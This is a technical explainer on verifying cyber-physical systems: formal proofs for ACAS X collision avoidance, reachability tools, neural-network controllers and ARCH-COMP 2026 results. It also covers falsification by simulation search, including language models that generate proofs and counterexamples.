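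The hybrid program has the same structure as the car's. In each round, ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or picks any new one whose safe region contains the current situation. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move. Jeannin and colleagues proved that no sequence of rounds leads to a near mid-air collision, so, as with the car's limit, checking the current situation is enough to guarantee safety from then on.

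The condition on the path refers to every future time t, which suits a proof but is far too slow to evaluate billions of times. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore also wrote the region's boundary by hand as a set of plain inequalities, and proved that the two versions agree. They had first tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities but found that much harder. Most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables.

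All of this rests on strong assumptions:

- ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and does not react.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot complies. The FAA's design model allows up to 5 s before the pilot responds with at least g/4, or 3 s and g/3 when the new advisory strengthens an earlier one.

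The proof allows for any climb or descent with a vertical acceleration of up to g/3 until the pilot responds. It keeps the speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so it covers any values an engineer puts in, and the regions also apply to later versions of ACAS X.

### Comparing the regions with the table

The proof does not yet cover the real table, which was not built from safe regions. Jeannin and colleagues therefore looked up the advisory that run 13 gives at every grid point and tested whether the point lies in that advisory's safe region. The grid combines 101 horizontal distances, 45 vertical separations, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of the previous advisory, which makes 648,591,384,375 points. Where the table's advisory failed, they counted the point as a counterexample if another advisory would have passed.

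| Pilot responds | Safe, or no advisory passes | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 s | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |
| At once | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% includes every point at which no advisory passes, so it is not the share of situations in which ACAS X is safe. The 2016 paper counts these points separately, but only among the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". No advisory passes at between 10 and 13 billion of those 196 billion points, or 5% to 7%. The counterexamples again numbered about 15 billion, nearly 8% of this smaller set.

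Collision risk needs a separate estimate from simulated traffic. The 2.3% figure is not the chance of an accident, because the grid is finest where encounters are most dangerous and doesn't weight each point by how often aircraft get into that situation.

### Advice that causes a near collision

In one counterexample, two aircraft fly head-on, 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s, so they pass after 22.2 s. The intruder starts 1,200 ft above the pilot's own aircraft and descends at 3,000 ft/min, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft reach the same altitude after 12 s, when they are still 1,840 ft apart horizontally. When they pass, the pilot's own aircraft is about 1,020 ft above the intruder.

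In run 13, the advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once and slows the climb at g/4 levels off after 6.2 s, having gained 155 ft. The intruder keeps descending, and by the time they pass it has lost 1,111 ft and is 66 ft below the pilot's aircraft, with almost no horizontal distance between them. Following the advice correctly has turned a miss of a thousand feet into a near mid-air collision.

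The safe-region test detects this because the intruder is only 72 ft above the levelled-off aircraft at 19.4 s, when the two come within 500 ft horizontally, and the region for "do not climb" requires more than 100 ft. "Maintain climb" passes the test because it keeps the pilot's aircraft at least 740 ft above the intruder throughout the dangerous period.

Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and traced much of the fault to its estimate of when the aircraft would pass. If that estimate were only 4 s too late, levelling off would look harmless, because by then the intruder would be more than 100 ft below. As a result, the development team began improving the timing components. However, the 2016 paper reports that the ACAS X team had found the same kind of behaviour independently of the proof, by testing in simulation, and that a later revision would address it.

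Other counterexamples involve missing advice. In one, the aircraft are 17,500 ft apart and closing at 2,350 ft/s, which leaves about 7 s before they meet. ACAS X gives no advice for one second. If it then orders a descent and the pilot takes 3 s to respond, the descent comes too late.

### Why a counterexample need not mean a collision

The 2015 comparison assumes the pilot will follow each advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often deliberately gives mild advice early in an encounter and strengthens it later if necessary. Its designers told Jeannin and colleagues that this made many of the counterexamples false alarms.

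The 2016 paper therefore defines a weaker standard, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Jeannin and colleagues proved regions for this standard too, and repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. This took about 8 days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the combination.

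Some of those that remain may be harmless too. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an advisory can fail the test and still work. The proofs also allow for the worst permitted behaviour during the pilot's delay, but few pilots would start climbing hard towards another aircraft. Aircraft do not always hold their vertical speed either, and many that are climbing or descending fast are about to level off.

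The safeable counterexamples deserve more attention than the rest because later advice can't repair them. In one, two descending aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft apart vertically, and are closing slowly. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at 2,000 ft/min and the strongest available descent advisory is 2,500 ft/min, so it can't get clear of the intruder by descending. An initial advisory of "do not descend" or "climb" would have worked.

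The counts can also mislead because a slower pilot can reduce the number of safeable counterexamples without making ACAS X safer. With a nearly steady pilot, lengthening the delay from 0 to 5 s cuts that number from 266 million to 32 million. At many points no advisory works if the pilot is slow, so those points move from the counterexamples to the hopeless cases, which rise from 11.0 to 11.6 billion.

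A pass is also limited, because the comparison checks only the grid points. Between them, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any corner of the grid cell. The comparison also leaves out sensor error and the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table and reserve the word "verification" for the regions.

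They turned many counterexamples into stress tests of the full system. They also proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance as a monitor that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also combines a KeYmaera X model with runtime monitoring, for the self-driving software Autoware.

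### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the hardest to defend, because the intruder's pilot may also manoeuvre. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the assumption by treating the encounter as a two-player game. The proof must hold even if the intruder, without being hostile, happens to make the worst possible manoeuvres.

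In the vertical model, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit c in either direction. The pilot has to commit to an acceleration first, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The pilot's winning strategy is to add c to the acceleration that would work against a straight-flying intruder. The pilot accelerates at g/4 + c instead of g/4 until the two aircraft separate vertically at the target rate, and at c from then on. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its limit, the relative motion is at least as good as before, so the old safe regions still apply as long as the pilot's aircraft can reach g/4 + c. Another model lets the intruder turn or speed up, within limits, so that the horizontal distance closes faster.

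The game theorem is more general than the 2015 theorem, but its guarantee about the pilot is weaker. The 2015 theorem covers every way of complying with an advisory, whereas the game theorem shows only that a winning response exists, which the pilot then has to fly. Taken literally, that response would require an airliner to keep accelerating upwards at c = g/4, adding about 480 ft/min to its climb rate every second, which it could not do for long. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved results for encounters of limited duration, which suit real aircraft better.

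### Keeping a proof when the design changes

Engineers often change their programs, but a proof covers only one program. Until recently, even a harmless change could mean redoing a large proof by hand. Prebet and Platzer reduce that work with refinement. One program refines another if it can reach only states that the other can also reach, so any safety proof for the more permissive program also covers the stricter one. They express these refinements as theorems in KeYmaera X, which lets an engineer replace part of a program and prove only the facts that the replacement needs.

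Their car example deals with the mismatch described earlier between a controller that senses continuously and one with a sampling period. They start from the proof for continuous sensing, which is easy. They delete the part of the motion beyond the braking point, add a clock, and replace the stopping distance in the controller's test with the longer limit for a given sampling period. Finally, they replace the continuous trigger with the clock. To justify this last change, they have to show that a car that passes the new test cannot cross the old braking point within one period, which is the same calculation that gave the 2.7 m above. The prover transfers the rest of the proof automatically.

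The gain is larger for ACAS X. The safety proof used the version of the safe region that refers to all future times. Transferring that proof to the plain inequalities had taken over 200 tactics, but takes 16 with refinement. Refinement cannot cover a change that lets the system do something new, so the engineer has to prove the new behaviour safe.

### Proofs written by AI

The other way to reduce the human effort is to have a language model write the proof. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a sequence of tactics. KeYmaera X runs them and reports where they fail. GPT-5 then summarises what it has learned and tries again.

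GPT-5 proved all five test problems, which KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve. They included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. Each proof took at most eight runs and $24 of model use. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system. A version that reread its full list of failed attempts instead of summaries solved only two of the five. GPT-5 is no longer the strongest model, so newer ones would probably do at least as well.

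One of the five shows that GPT-5 can find the idea behind a proof as well as the routine steps. A forest department must keep predator and prey populations above set minimums forever, but can add animals only at unpredictable times. The two populations have an equilibrium at which neither changes, so if the department tops both up to that point, they stay there however long it is until the next chance to add animals. GPT-5 built a 49-line proof around this plan, using the invariant that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium value.

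The kernel checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust GPT-5, but it doesn't check whether the formula being proved is the right one. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested language models on writing such formulas for 20 hard undergraduate problems about motion. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of them with five attempts each, compared with 45% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o. The real rate for o3 may be higher, because the best attempts at the six problems no model solved were too complex for the automatic checker to judge.

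Kabra and colleagues give an example of a small modelling error. A point travels half its distance at one speed and the rest at two others, and the formula should be true only for the correct average speed. In the first draft, the player who controls the motion could run every phase for zero seconds, so the point never moved and the formula was true for any average speed. Kabra and colleagues caught the error because their checker compares each formula with the textbook answer. Engineers modelling a new car or aircraft have no textbook answer, but Kabra and colleagues suggest they can compare the model's predictions with measurements from test runs.

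## Computing every state a system can reach

The proof of the braking rule worked only because someone found an invariant for it. Reachability analysis doesn't need one. A program starts from a set of states, computes every state the controller and the plant can reach from there, and checks whether any of those states is unsafe. One computation covers infinitely many runs, although it usually follows them only for a limited time.

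### Advancing a set of states

Suppose the car approaching an obstacle travels at exactly 20 m/s, and its gap is somewhere between 35.5 and 36.5 m. A simple tool could describe sets as boxes, with a lowest and a highest value for each variable. It would handle one sampling period of 0.1 s as follows:

1. It finds the possible commands. The rule allows acceleration only at a gap of 36.0 m or more, so some of these cars must brake at 6 m/s² and others may accelerate at 2 m/s². The tool therefore allows any acceleration from −6 to 2 m/s².
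2. It advances the set. The cars travel between 1.97 and 2.01 m and end the period at between 19.4 and 20.2 m/s.
3. It encloses the result in a new box, with gaps from 33.49 to 34.53 m and speeds from 19.4 to 20.2 m/s.
4. It checks whether the box overlaps the unsafe set, which here means a gap below zero. There is no overlap, so it starts again from the new box.

The enclosure must contain the states at every moment of the period, so a reachability tool cannot miss a collision that happens between two checks, as a co-simulation can. The tool also has to allow for its own calculation errors, because most differential equations have no simple exact solution. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool JuliaReach does this. It computes an approximate solution for a short step, adds an error margin, and puts the result back into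 the equations. If the outcome fits inside the margin, the true solution does too. Otherwise JuliaReach widens the margin or shortens the step. The report covers nonlinear systems in ARCH-COMP, an unranked yearly contest in which developers run verification tools on shared problems.

### Why "safe" is final and "possibly unsafe" is not

The new box contains every state that the cars can reach, and also some that none of them can. One corner of the box represents a car 33.49 m from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s, which would hit it at 2.5 m/s even under full braking. No car in the model can reach that state, because the box combines the gap of a car that has to brake with the speed of a car that can accelerate. A car that starts 35.5 m away has to brake, so it ends the period at 19.4 m/s. A car that accelerates to 20.2 m/s started at least 36.0 m away and can just stop in time.

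Tool designers accept this excess because it cannot make an unsafe model look safe. If the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the smaller set of truly reachable states. If it does, the overlap may lie entirely in the excess, so the result is only "possibly unsafe".

Splitting the starting set can remove a false alarm. If the tool handles the cars below the 36.0 m limit separately, it can apply braking to all of them, and the impossible corner disappears. To confirm a real danger, a tool needs a run that fails. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers neural-network controllers, describes how CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, finds one. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation could be wrong. Each contest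 problem therefore ends as verified, falsified or unknown.

### How the enclosure grows

The excess is most harmful when it feeds into later steps. The standard example is a system that only rotates its state, by 45° at each step. A frictionless mass on a spring does this when its position is plotted against its velocity in suitable units, with eight steps to a full cycle.

An upright square whose sides are 1 unit from the centre stands on a corner after one step, with its corners √2 (about 1.41) units from the centre. The smallest upright box around it is therefore √2 times as wide as the original square. At the next step the tool rotates this larger box, so the new enclosure is wider again by a factor of √2. After eight steps, or one full swing, every state is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square. After two full swings it is 256 times as wide.

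Rump and Kashiwagi call this the wrapping effect in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* and describe it as a major obstacle to following differential equations over longer times. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

Shorter steps make the problem worse in this example, because every extra step adds another round of wrapping. A turn through a small angle θ widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so a full swing widens it by a factor of about 200 in steps of 10° and about 480 in steps of 1°. In co-simulation, by contrast, a smaller step normally reduces the error.

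### Shapes that turn with the state

The remedy is to use a shape that can rotate, and Rump and Kashiwagi list slanted boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of arrows. It contains every point that can be reached from the centre by moving forwards or backwards along each arrow, up to its full length. The square above is a zonotope with one horizontal and one vertical arrow. The tool rotates it by rotating the two arrows, which adds no excess. After eight steps, the arrows are back in their original positions and the set has its original size.

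Every disturbance adds arrows, which increases memory use and computing time. Tools therefore merge the small arrows, although the result may then include some states the system cannot reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers linear systems, includes a platoon of three vehicles that must keep their distance even if they lose radio contact at arbitrary times. CORA kept up to 400 arrows per state variable and took 8 s to prove the looser of two distance limits. For the tighter limit, it used 800 arrows per variable and shorter time steps, and took 25 s.

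Nonlinear equations can turn a set with straight edges into a curved one, which a zonotope then has to cover with straight edges. Rump and Kashiwagi give a case in which zonotope arithmetic produces a wider range than plain intervals. If x lies between 1 and 3, then x times x lies between 1 and 9, but the standard zonotope formula gives −1 to 9. A later division by this result fails because the range includes zero. Their software avoids the failure by keeping a plain interval alongside each zonotope.

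Tools also use curved shapes or split the starting set. Geretti and colleagues report that, in a problem with two coupled oscillators, CORA had to split the set into 13 parts to stop the enclosure from growing uncontrollably, and took 571 s. JuliaReach, whose shapes are polynomials with an error margin, took 0.4 s.

### Barrier certificates

Engineers can also prove safety without computing the reachable set, by finding a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state with three properties:

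- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

A run that starts at zero or below can then never become positive, so it can't reach an unsafe state. For a car under full braking, B = v² − 2b × gap is a barrier certificate. It stays constant while the car brakes, and it is another form of the invariant from the braking proof.

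PRoTECT, a tool in the nonlinear contest, searches for certificates automatically. It assumes that B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients and rewrites the three conditions to require that certain expressions be sums of squares, which can never be negative. An optimisation program then looks for coefficients that meet these requirements.

A certificate proves safety for all time unless the engineer adds a time limit. In a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions, the contest required safety over 20 units of time, and PRoTECT proved it for all time in 4.4 s. But PRoTECT handles only polynomial equations, which excludes the sines and cosines in the equations of a steering car, and it could not attempt the problems that switch between modes. For the coupled oscillators it took 338 s, and the solver was numerically unstable, so the certificate holds only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If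 the search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe.

### System sizes in the 2026 contest

The largest systems in ARCH-COMP are linear. One problem models heat spreading through a block as a grid of points, each with its own temperature. CORA handled 125,000 points in 20 minutes, but neither of the two tools solved the version with a million points, whose equations would fill 8 terabytes as an ordinary matrix. The field can handle larger systems, and Althoff and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on ones with up to a billion dimensions. The heat problem is also easier than its size suggests, because the only unknown is one starting temperature, there are no disturbances, and the question concerns only the centre of the block.

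Randomly generated problems are a better guide to ordinary use, because developers can't tune their tools for them in advance. CORA solved all six, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 s, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100 variables.

Nonlinear problems are far smaller than linear ones. One, with ten variables, models a car following a planned path through traffic despite disturbances and measurement errors. Three tools verified it, in 32 to 573 s. JuliaReach was the fastest, but it solved an easier version of the problem because it treated each disturbance as an unknown constant, while the other tools allowed disturbances to change at any time.

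### Controllers that are neural networks

A neural network can replace the formula or rule that turns measurements into commands. It passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. The most common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A tool bounds a network's output by pushing a set of inputs through the layers. If a ReLU's sum lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. A neuron whose sum can have either sign has two cases, so 300 such neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Many tools enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines. For the neuron above, the output never exceeds 2/3 × (sum + 1). Combining these lines across the layers gives upper and lower bounds on the command that are linear in the measurements.

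Early work analysed the network alone. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, had such a large table of scores that researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. In 2017 a team at Stanford University used a purpose-built solver, Reluplex, to prove properties of some of these networks. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value if the intruder is distant and much slower. Such a property covers a single run of the network and doesn't show where the aircraft will go.

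To answer that question, a tool has to analyse the network and the plant together. In each sampling period, it bounds the network's command for the current set of states, then computes which states the plant can reach under those commands. It also has to track how the command depends on the state. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the network's command is −0.5x, and the next state is x plus the command. The next state is then 0.5x, so the set halves in size at every step. If the tool records only that the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed set is about 58 times its original size, although the real set has shrunk to about a thousandth. The tool CROWN-Reach avoids this error by inserting the network's straight-line bounds directly into the plant's equations.

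### Closed-loop results

Four tools took part in the 2026 neural-network category, which used the same 12 problems as the year before. The outcomes hardly changed, and only JuliaReach became notably faster. The table lists six of the problems.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools verified it |
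| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | CORA verified it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | Only CORA verified it, with each side of the starting set cut to 40% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The number of variables doesn't explain which problems are hard. The cart has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 s, so the excess can grow at each of 500 steps. For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The starting set probably matters too. At its fastest corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slightly loose enclosure overlaps the unsafe set almost immediately. JuliaReach did verify the controller after the tool's developers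 halved the range of starting speeds.

The choice of training method can make a network easier to verify. In a robot navigation problem, researchers trained one network on individual states and another on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 s to verify the first and 2.3 s to verify the second.

The result of verification can depend on how the controller is modelled. Three tools verified a network that balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 s. A fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and the same network fails when modelled that way. The braking example showed the opposite, as a rule that is safe with continuous sensing causes a crash when sensing is periodic.

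One problem continues the work on ACAS X. Every second, one of nine small networks, depending on the previous advisory, chooses the next one. The intruder is about 130 ft below the pilot's own aircraft, which is descending towards it at one of four speeds. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted range of accelerations, the tools verified the two slower descents (1,170 and 1,350 ft/min) and found violations for the two faster ones (1,530 and 1,710 ft/min). When the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent passed.

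The contest's property requires 100 ft of vertical separation during the first 10 s, but the aircraft begin 25 s from meeting horizontally. These violations are not near mid-air collisions, because the aircraft still have at least 15 s to separate.

### Replacing traditional controllers in Simulink

A network's command is easier to bound if the model around it contains a hard limit. The braking example relied on such a limit, which let the tool assume an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² whatever the controller computed. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared the block types in 31 traditional and 31 AI-enabled Simulink models to examine whether such limits remain when engineers replace a traditional controller with a learned one. Blocks that cap a signal or its rate of change appear in 32.3% of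 the traditional controllers and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones.

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the limits have moved into training, where penalties discourage forbidden commands, so nobody can see the limits by inspecting the finished model. Their numbers support this only weakly. Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and share one standard template, which has none of the blocks the study counts as limits. Four of the other eight have them, a higher share than among the traditional controllers. The six traditional controllers that use model predictive control also have none, and that method usually handles limits inside its own calculation. The study's count also includes blocks for friction and backlash, which don't limit commands. The study compared the structure of the models and did not test whether either kind of controller is safer.

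The 13 practitioners in its survey rated these blocks as more essential in AI-enabled models than in traditional ones (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5), although fewer AI-enabled models contain them. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that the practitioners mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. If so, someone reviewing a model manually could think the controller has protection that it doesn't have.

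### Limits of time, size and sight

Verifying that a system is safe for 5 s does not show that it stays safe afterwards. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes at 2 m/s², and the following car must keep a safe distance for 5 s. All four tools verified the network, but the benchmark's equations show that a car that ignored the one ahead and held its speed would also pass. That car would break the safe distance after about 6.7 s and crash after about 10 s. Testing a deliberately bad controller reveals this weakness, as it did for the cruise-control proof described earlier.

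A tool can sometimes extend a result to all time. For one version of the platoon, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and checked that the system later returned inside the enlarged set. The states already computed therefore include every state the system can reach afterwards. This was the only result in the linear category without a time limit.

Splitting the starting set takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. CROWN-Reach verified the drone by splitting only four of its 12 variables, which cut the starting set into 1,024 parts. Splitting all 12 into eight pieces each would give 69 billion parts. The networks are also small, with no more than a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. They are all feedforward networks, which keep no memory between uses. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) distinguishes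 these from recurrent networks, whose internal memory would add more variables to the state.

The contest's networks receive quantities such as distance and speed, so the tool can work out their possible inputs from the set of states. This doesn't work for a network that steers from camera images, which receives millions of pixel values. To verify it, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce at each position, in any weather and light and with any object in view, and nobody can write one. The engineer also can't assume that similar images lead to similar commands, since changes that people hardly notice can make an image network give a wrong answer.

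The usual way around this is to leave the camera out and assume that its software reports each quantity to within a stated error. The verdict then depends on that error bound, which only measurements can support. In the traffic problem, the car's reported position is always within 0.002 m of its true position, which is far more accurate than a camera on a moving car is likely to be.

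## Searching simulations for failures

Falsification needs only a simulation that runs, whereas reachability tools need equations for every part of the loop. An optimiser chooses the inputs for one run, scores the result, and uses the score to choose inputs that are more likely to make the next run fail. The search ends when a run violates the safety property, and engineers can replay that run to see what went wrong.

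### Turning a requirement into a number

A bare verdict of "safe" or "crashed" gives an optimiser little to work with, because a car that stops 10 m short of an obstacle and one that stops 10 cm short are both safe. Falsification tools therefore state the property in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for claims about quantities that change over time. From the formula and a recorded run they compute the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. For the car approaching an obstacle, the property is

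always[0, 10] (gap > 0)

which means that the gap stays above zero for the first 10 seconds. The robustness of a run is then the smallest gap in those 10 seconds. The simulated car has to be able to drive through the obstacle, because a simulation that stops on contact would give every crash the same score of zero.

Longer formulas combine simple comparisons, and the table gives the usual rules. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) also uses these rules and treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive.

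| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| gap > 0 | The gap |
| not P | The robustness of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two values |
| P or Q | The larger of the two values |
| always[a, b] P | The lowest value of P between a and b seconds from now |
| eventually[a, b] P | The highest value of P between a and b seconds from now |

A statement of the form "if P then Q" counts as "(not P) or Q". Such statements can express requirements with exact timing. In 2014, Toyota engineers published a model of an engine's fuel control, which researchers still use as a test problem. The controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel close to a target while the driver moves the throttle. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give one of its requirements as

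always[11, 50] (if the throttle jumps, then always[1, 5] (error < 0.008))

After any sudden throttle change between 11 and 50 seconds into the run, the relative error in the ratio must stay below 0.8% from one to five seconds after the change.

### Searching for weak brakes

The proof of the braking rule assumed that the car brakes at b = 6 m/s². A falsification tool can test what happens if the real brakes differ, while the controller still uses the rule for 6. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and its gap is a few millimetres under the 36.0 m limit, so the controller brakes. The car needs 200/b metres to stop, which makes the robustness 36.0 − 200/b. If the tool may choose any b from 4 to 8 m/s², a search could go like this:

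1. At b = 8, the car stops with 11.0 m to spare.
2. At b = 6, it has 2.7 m to spare. The score has dropped, so the optimiser keeps reducing b.
3. At b = 5.5, the score is −0.4 m. The car has hit the obstacle, and the search stops.

The rule was proved for b = 6. At b = 4, as on a poor road, the car hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). A rule for b = 4 would let the car accelerate at this speed only if the gap were at least 53.0 m.

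The result depends on which inputs the tool is allowed to vary. With the starting gap fixed just under the limit, only brakes weaker than 5.56 m/s² cause a crash. If the tool can also vary the gap, it can put the car exactly at the limit, where the controller accelerates for one more period. Any braking below 6 m/s² then causes a crash, and at 5.9 m/s² the car hits the obstacle at 2.6 m/s.

The starting gap also shows how a search can beat random sampling. With brakes of 6 m/s², a car that starts at 37.0 m stops with 1.0 m to spare, one at 36.5 m with 0.5 m, and one at the limit with none. Just below the limit, the controller brakes at once, so the spare distance jumps to 2.7 m. The programming error from the co-simulation section makes the rule 0.1 m too short. Only about one random starting distance in 20 exposes the error, but an optimiser that follows the falling spare distance from 37.0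 m moves directly towards the faulty band. If its last step is longer than 0.1 m, however, it can jump over the band, reach the larger spare distance on the other side, and turn back.

### How the tools choose the next run

Two MATLAB toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), influenced most falsification tools. The engineer supplies a simulation, an STL formula and a permitted range for each input. An input such as throttle position can follow infinitely many curves, so the tool describes each curve by its values at a few chosen times and interpolates the rest. With seven values for the throttle and three for the brake, the tool searches over ten numbers.

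Simulated annealing is a common way to search simulations for failures. The optimiser makes a random change to the inputs and keeps it if the robustness falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the robustness, which helps it escape from regions where no small change lowers the robustness. It does this less often as the search goes on.

Some simulations take hours per run, which is too slow for a direct search. For these, the tool ARIsTEO fits a rough, fast approximation to a few runs of the original model and searches that instead. It checks any failure it finds on the original model. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation.

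The score can also hide how close a run is to a violation. One contest requirement for a car with an automatic gearbox is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 s, the speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 s. A run meets this requirement if the engine reaches 3,000 or the speed stays below 50, and its score is the larger of the margins on those two conditions. Suppose two runs both peak at 3,400 revolutions per minute, and in the first 8 s the car reaches a speed of 60 in one and 20 in the other. The speed margins are −10 and 30, but both runs score 400 because the engine margin is larger. The score therefore doesn't show the optimiser that the first run is closer to a violation. The tool ForeSee addresses this by scoring one part of the formula at a time and treating the other parts as true or false.

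Gears cause a different problem because the selected gear is always a whole number. The score for a requirement about gear changes takes only a few values and is constant over large regions of the input space, so the optimiser has no slope to follow there.

### Results from the 2026 contest

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP had eight entrants in 2026. Each tool had ten attempts at breaking each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations they took, under rules that limit how often an input may jump.

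| Requirement | Random sampling | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 (1,132) | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (1) |
| Gearbox stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 of 10 (48) | 10 of 10 (37) | 10 of 10 (23) | 10 of 10 (161) |
| Timed condition on the gaps in a line of five cars | 10 of 10 (37) | 10 of 10 (32) | 10 of 10 (4.5) | 7 of 10 (251) |
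| Toyota engine, error after throttle jumps | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (102) | No result | 10 of 10 (1.3) |
| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 paces in 10 s | 6 of 10 (576) | 10 of 10 (201) | No result | 10 of 10 (4.8) |

Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates the score across the inputs and samples where a low score looks likely. Its figures come from the 2025 contest. It is at a disadvantage because it spreads one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a model. CRLFal trains a neural network to choose the inputs and rewards it whenever a partial run moves towards a violation. It used at most 100 simulations per attempt. GLLMPro uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to generate up to eight inputs at a time.

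Khandait and colleagues decline to name a best tool, and the results in the table support that decision. GLLMPro finds a speed-limit violation in its first simulation, which random sampling never does, but it needs more than three times as many simulations as random sampling to find a violation of the gear requirement. Random sampling does well wherever failures are common, so a tool's success means little unless it is compared with random sampling.

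A reported failure can be wrong. The ARCH-COMP organisers began to check failing inputs independently in 2021 and immediately found several problems, according to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*. The checks still catch discrepancies. FalCAuN evaluates a run only at separate moments, so some of the failures it reports disappear when the checker looks at the whole run. In another case, a throttle value just under the forbidden 61.2 degrees became exactly 61.2 when the tool saved it to a file.

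### Language models as falsifiers

An ordinary optimiser has no information about the system before its first run, because it treats the inputs as plain numbers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, September 2026) tests whether a language model can do better by using the names of the signals. It replaces the optimiser with GPT-5 mini. The prompt contains the STL formula, the name and range of each input, and the last ten attempts, each with its score, some of the resulting output values and the moment in the run that determined the score. GPT-5 mini proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and a separate program computes the robustness.

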